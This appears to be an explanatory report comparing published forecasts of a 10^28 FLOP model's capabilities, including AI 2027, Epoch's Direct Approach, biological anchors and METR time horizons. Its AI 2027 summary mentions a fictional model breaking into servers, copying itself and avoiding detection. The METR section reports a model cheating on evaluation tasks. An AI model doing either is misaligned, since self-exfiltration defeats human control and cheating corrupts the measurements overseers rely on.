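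A large number of forecasters can produce the same effect even if none of them hides anything. Suppose 1,000 people guess three benchmark scores, and each guess has a 10% chance of being within five points of the actual score. On average, one person will get all three right by luck. If people share that person's predictions widely and forget the other 999 sets, that person's method will look excellent.

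Surveys and tournaments reduce this problem because they record every forecast before the results are known, but they don't remove it, because some questions are never resolved. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. Benchmarks also become unusable for checking forecasts when developers stop reporting them or researchers find them faulty.

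The choice of benchmarks adds another bias. Epoch projected performance only on benchmarks where models had already begun to improve, so its record doesn't show how often forecasts succeed for abilities that current models still lack.

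## What do published extrapolations say a 10^28 FLOP model could do?

Published forecasts for a 10^28 FLOP model range from a fast but erratic programmer to a system that could automate science. The scenario *AI 2027* puts it between a coding assistant that needs close management and a nearly expert research engineer. Epoch AI's Direct Approach implies a 16% to 23% chance that 10^28 FLOP would be enough for economically transformative AI with 2023 methods, and a 35% to 48% chance if methods keep improving until 2028. An older forecasting model based on the human brain implies a chance of less than 10%. Extending recent trends in test scores suggests that ten times more compute is equivalent to six to seventeen months of normal progress, depending on how much of that progress compute caused.

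### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In late 2025, OpenBrain has a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP and is building data centres that could train one with 10^28 FLOP, which a note says would take 150 days. *AI 2027* describes 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times GPT-4's compute, but it also gives GPT-4's compute as 2×10^25 FLOP, which would make the ratio 500.

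The sizes of the training runs come from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. Two of the models are close to 10^28 FLOP:

| | Agent-1 | Agent-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | February 2026 | March 2027 |
| Training compute | 4×10^27 FLOP | 2×10^28 FLOP |
| Strengths | solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, hacks well, knows every field at PhD level | designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts |
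| Limits | fails at simple long tasks, such as a video game it hasn't played before | chooses what to research only as well as a below-average scientist at the company |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.5x at first, later 2x | 3x |

A 10^28 FLOP model would fall between Agent-1 and Agent-2. Agent-1 could already give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though the company's safety team doesn't know whether it would try.

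Only part of this forecast follows from compute. Dean derives the size of each run from the world's supply of AI chips (which he expects to grow 2.25x a year), the leading company's share of that supply, and the fraction of that share the company uses for training. He calls his estimates of supply and company shares informed forecasts, and his estimate of how the company divides its compute a best guess. The forecasts of abilities have a looser basis. For 2025 and 2026 the scenario extends trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, with algorithms supplying about half of all progress, but it has no formula for converting 10^28 FLOP into a level of skill.

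After 2026, the scenario depends mostly on AI systems speeding up AI research. Dean has the company add another 2×10^28 FLOP of training between March and December 2027, which only doubles Agent-2's total. Over the same year, the research speedup from AI rises from 4x to 2,000x, and the best model goes from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human, while shrinking from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. Nearly all of the gain in capability comes from better algorithms, so the final superintelligence isn't a forecast of what 10^28 FLOP can do. AI 2027 says that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster.

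Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, though they knew that any particular detail might be unlikely.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified was behind, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. AI's effect on the pace of research was also behind, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of that effect at the start of 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and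 staff moves that date to mid-2030.

By autumn 2026, real models were further behind the scenario in compute than in ability. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used just under 10^27 FLOP, a level the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, had reached by May 2025. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the speedup the scenario attributes to Agent-1, a 4×10^27 FLOP model, by January 2027. If both figures are right, real models needed less compute than the fictional ones to have a similar effect. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers model improvement, while the scenario's figure covers algorithmic progress alone, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute its models used.

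The scenario's most important weakness is that it illustrates in detail one possible answer to what capabilities a given amount of compute produces, but offers little evidence for that answer over others. A note to the grading acknowledges that most of the forecasters' uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive comes from not knowing the answer to this question.

### The Direct Approach: how long could the model pass for a human expert?

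Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach in 2023 as a way to estimate a model's ability from its loss, without using benchmarks. They ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. If the judge would need more text than a whole piece of work contains, the model can do that work as well as the expert, at least as far as the judge can tell.

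The loss gives the answer for an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the human and the model each are to write any given text:

- Suppose the text is human. The judge compares the probability that a human would write each token with the probability that the model would.
- The model's average surprise at human text is its loss, L. A perfect predictor's average surprise is the irreducible loss, E. Each token therefore shifts the judge's log-odds towards "human" by L − E on average.
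- A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, a shift of ln 9 = 2.2 nats.
- The judge needs about 2.2/(L − E) tokens.

The reducible loss, L − E, is 0.047 nats at 10^28 FLOP with the central coefficients from Epoch AI's forecasting model. The ideal judge therefore needs 2.2/0.047 = 46 tokens, or about 35 words. At GPT-4's scale, it would need 18 tokens. Epoch printed one coefficient as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4, but correcting it only lowers the 10^28 FLOP result from 46 tokens to 41.

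Real people are much worse judges, so Epoch multiplies the ideal judge's text length by a "human slowdown" factor, with a median of 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of 10 and 290. These numbers come from a poll of Epoch's staff, because nobody had measured how quickly trained people can tell the two kinds of text apart. With the median factor, a 10^28 FLOP model could pass for a human scientist for about 2,500 tokens, compared with about 5,600 in an average scientific paper.

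Epoch's target is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did if widely used. It assumes that a model could be transformative if it could write long enough passages of scientific text that were indistinguishable from real ones. The required length is another guess, with a median of about 21,000 tokens and an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000.

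The last step converts that length into compute. Under Epoch's scaling law, the reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.154, so doubling the length takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 2,500 to 21,000 tokens takes about a million times as much, which puts the median requirement at 10^34 FLOP.

Epoch then lowers the probability of small compute requirements, since training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also treats the estimate as a soft upper bound, because a model may be able to do science without imitating scientists perfectly. It therefore reduces each value's distance from 10^25 by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which lowers the median from 10^34 to about 3×10^31 FLOP.

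The table gives the resulting probabilities, calculated from Epoch's inputs with the scaling law held fixed. The calculation makes the first adjustment by removing all values below 10^25, which is cruder than Epoch's own procedure. The second column replaces Epoch's scaling law with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| | Epoch's inputs | With the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at 10^28 FLOP | 0.047 | 0.028 |
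| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 46 | 80 |
| Tokens a human judge needs | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Median requirement before adjustments | 10^34 FLOP | 8×10^31 FLOP |
| Chance that 10^28 is enough, before adjustments | 19% | 26% |
| Chance after both adjustments | 16% | 23% |
| The same, with the methods of 2028 | 35% | 48% |

The last row allows for algorithmic progress. Epoch states the requirement in effective compute, which is the FLOP needed with 2023's methods. If methods improve 3x a year for five years, a 10^28 FLOP run in early 2028 is equivalent to 2.4×10^30 FLOP with 2023's methods, or 243 times as much. Epoch started from a rate of about 2.5x a year, which came from research on image recognition, and used another poll to adjust it for language models.

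These probabilities are less informative than they look, because with Epoch's inputs, one standard deviation of the compute requirement is a factor of about ten million. Most of the spread comes from the two polled numbers. For 21,000 tokens, the unadjusted requirement is about 2×10^29 FLOP with a slowdown factor of 290 and more than 10^38 FLOP with a factor of 10.

The scaling law adds further uncertainty because the method depends entirely on the reducible loss, which is the small difference between the predicted loss and its floor, E. The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03 nats. If the true floor were 0.03 nats lower and the predicted loss stayed the same, the reducible loss would roughly double and the ideal judge would need 38 tokens instead of 80, the same effect as cutting compute about sixtyfold.

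A model can also be capable without imitating people well. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 include proofs that a computer can check, and those proofs are equally valid whether or not a reader could tell that a model wrote them. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and can make a model's writing less like a human's, so a model could transform science even if an ideal judge could recognise its writing within a sentence. This supports treating the requirement as an upper bound, but the method doesn't show how far below the bound the true requirement is, and the factor of five-sevenths is another guess.

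With these inputs and its projections of spending and hardware, Epoch's model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch cautioned that this was the output of an extrapolation and not its overall view.

### Biological anchors: how much computation does a brain need?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that the model combines this estimate with a forecast of when a developer could afford that much compute. Only the compute estimate bears on what 10^28 FLOP could do.

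Cotra started from several quantities in nature that might be comparable to training, including the computation a person's brain performs before adulthood. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, an essay that builds on her work, cites a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second for the brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs 10^22 to 10^26 operations by age 30. GPT-4's training run was within that range, and a 10^28 FLOP run would be 100 times the top of it. Since GPT-4 did not transform the economy, current training methods must be less efficient than human learning, or the comparison must be wrong in some other way.

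Cotra gave more weight to a different anchor, a neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. Its training compute is roughly

compute per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle term is the horizon, which is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It may be a second for predicting the next word and could be months for running a research project. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a day multiplies the requirement by 86,400. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons and gave them a combined weight of 65%, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. Most of the remaining weight went to anchors based on a human lifetime, the size of the genome and the whole history of evolution.

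The result was a distribution covering many orders of magnitude, with little of it near 10^28 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the full model put the arrival of such AI around the 2050s, with less than a 10% chance of it arriving as early as today's typical forecast. It also reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year. Starting from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, that growth reaches 10^28 in 2028. The model's probability of such AI by then was still below 10%, so its probability that 10^28 FLOP or less would be enough must also have been below 10%.

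Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten puts her figure at 30% a year and the actual one at 200%, or 3x. Over eight years the difference is large:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Gain from 2020 to 2028 | 10^28 FLOP in 2028, in 2020 terms |
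|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 8 | 8×10^28 FLOP |
| 3x | 6,561 | 7×10^31 FLOP |

The corrected figure is nearly three orders of magnitude further into her distribution, so her anchors would now give the same run a much higher chance. When a critic applied Epoch's growth rates to Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The main objection, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made at the time, is that a brain's computation may have no useful relation to the computation needed to train a machine, just as aeroplanes don't need the same energy as birds. Astral Codex Ten replies that progress has been about as smooth as Cotra expected, and that her estimate hardly changes if you keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. But smooth progress doesn't show that the brain's computation is the right threshold,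 and an average can be reasonable because errors in opposite directions cancel.

The *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) is more favourable to a 10^28 FLOP run, but it covers only tasks a person can do in one second. It estimates that a network with between 2×10^12 and 2×10^16 parameters could match the brain on any such task. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a 10^28 FLOP run should use 1.1×10^13 parameters, which is near the bottom of that range. A model of that size would be large enough for any one-second task if the brain's computation is at the low end of the estimates. The essay treats its range as an upper bound, since most tasks use only a small part of the brain. Its estimates don't show that a model of this size could chain one-second steps into a month of sound work.

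### Measuring the step in existing models

Another forecast avoids brains and judges and asks which pair of existing models differs by the same factor in compute. Suppose the largest model of 2026 used 1.3×10^27 FLOP for pre-training and one in 2028 uses 2×10^28. The calculation has four steps:

- The 2028 model has 15 times the compute.
- If it is also a sparser mixture of experts, that might be worth another factor of two, for 30x in total.
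- A shortage of text takes away some of the benefit, leaving perhaps 20x.
- A model 20 times below the 2026 model would have used about 6×10^25 FLOP.

The last figure is roughly the effective size of the model that probably became GPT-4o and, after much more post-training, GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have used three times as much compute to train it, but on a smaller network than is optimal. GPT-5.1 was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, is the 1.3×10^27 FLOP model, the 2028 model should exceed Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 exceeds Sonnet 4.5. A run of exactly 10^28 FLOP would have 10 times the effective compute instead of 20, which is about three-quarters of that step on a logarithmic scale.

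This comparison is easier to picture than a loss of 1.8 nats, but outsiders guessed every compute figure in it. It also attributes the entire difference between the two Claude models to pre-training. Anthropic released them about nine months apart, so it had time to improve its data and reinforcement learning. If those improvements caused half of the difference, more compute would produce only half of the improvement.

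### The two yardsticks still in use

Most single benchmarks no longer separate the best models, so forecasters mainly rely on two broader measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the same S-curve that forecasters use for single tests. Epoch fits all the numbers together, so a model can get an index value without taking every test. The unit has no meaning of its own. GPT-4 is at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, according to Epoch's September 2026 page on Astra and its earlier tables. The index needs benchmarks that the best models still partly fail. If a model gets nearly everything right, the fit can tell that its capability is high but not how high.

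The second is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it took skilled people, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against that time. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that it was at least 16 hours.

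METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of those tasks take people that long. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks near that length, as well as shorter and longer ones. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate by many hours.

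Newer measurements haven't solved this. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model cheated on so many tasks that METR did not consider the figures robust. As of early October, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter than the 50% horizon and so still falls within the range of METR's tasks. METR puts it at 38 minutes for GPT-5, 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 186 minutes for Mythos Preview. GPT-5 came out less than two months before Sonnet 4.5, so the fivefold increase from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview is also a rough estimate of the increase from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5. Another fivefold increase from Mythos Preview would take the 80% horizon to 15 hours, or about two working days.

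### A naive estimate, and what is wrong with it

The ECI of the best model has risen about 15 points a year since 2024, while the compute of the largest runs has grown about 5x a year over the longer term. A factor of 5 is 0.7 of an order of magnitude, so if compute caused the whole rise, each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 ÷ 0.7, or about 21 points. Astra scores 167 at roughly 10^27 FLOP, so a 10^28 FLOP model would score about 188. That gain would be almost as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

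Compute alone can't explain GPT-5's gain over GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher, which on this line would require about 14 times GPT-4's compute, or 3×10^26 FLOP. It probably used no more than three times GPT-4's compute, which corresponds to 10 points on the line. The other 14 points must have come from other sources, mainly reasoning and better post-training.

The next table shows the gain from a tenfold increase in compute if compute accounts for only a share of the improvement. The last column applies the same shares to time horizons, using Anthropic's doubling time of roughly four months from *When AI builds itself*.

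| Compute's share of past gains | ECI points from 10x compute | Equivalent to normal progress over | Time horizon grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 17 months | 20x |
| Half | 11 | 9 months | 4.4x |
| A third | 7 | 6 months | 2.7x |

If compute accounted for half of the progress, better methods, data and post-training together had the same effect as another 5x of compute each year, which is within the range of published estimates for algorithmic progress. If compute accounted for a third, they had the same effect as another 25x a year. That is well above the central estimates, though possible for a period in which developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning.

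The table shows the effect of compute alone, as if OpenAI retrained Astra now with ten times as much. A model released in March 2028 would also benefit from about 18 months of other improvements. At past rates, these would add about 11 points if compute's share is a half and 15 if it is a third, bringing the total to 189 in both cases. The naive estimate of 188 could therefore be right for a model released on schedule, even though it wrongly attributes the whole gain to compute.

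Finding the right share would require plotting recent models by compute and ECI and measuring how far they lie from a common line. This isn't possible for the newest models, because their developers don't disclose their training compute. Outside guesses of Mythos Preview's compute differ by a factor of 2.6, which equals 9 ECI points on the steepest line. That is more than the 8-point jump from Opus 4.6 that compute would have to explain. An estimate that Epoch labels speculative can be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, or 32 points on the same line.

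Extrapolating scores from compute would be circular if the compute estimates were themselves based on benchmark scores. Even if developers disclosed their compute totals, two models with the same total FLOP could score many points apart if their developers divided the compute differently or let the models reason for different lengths of time.
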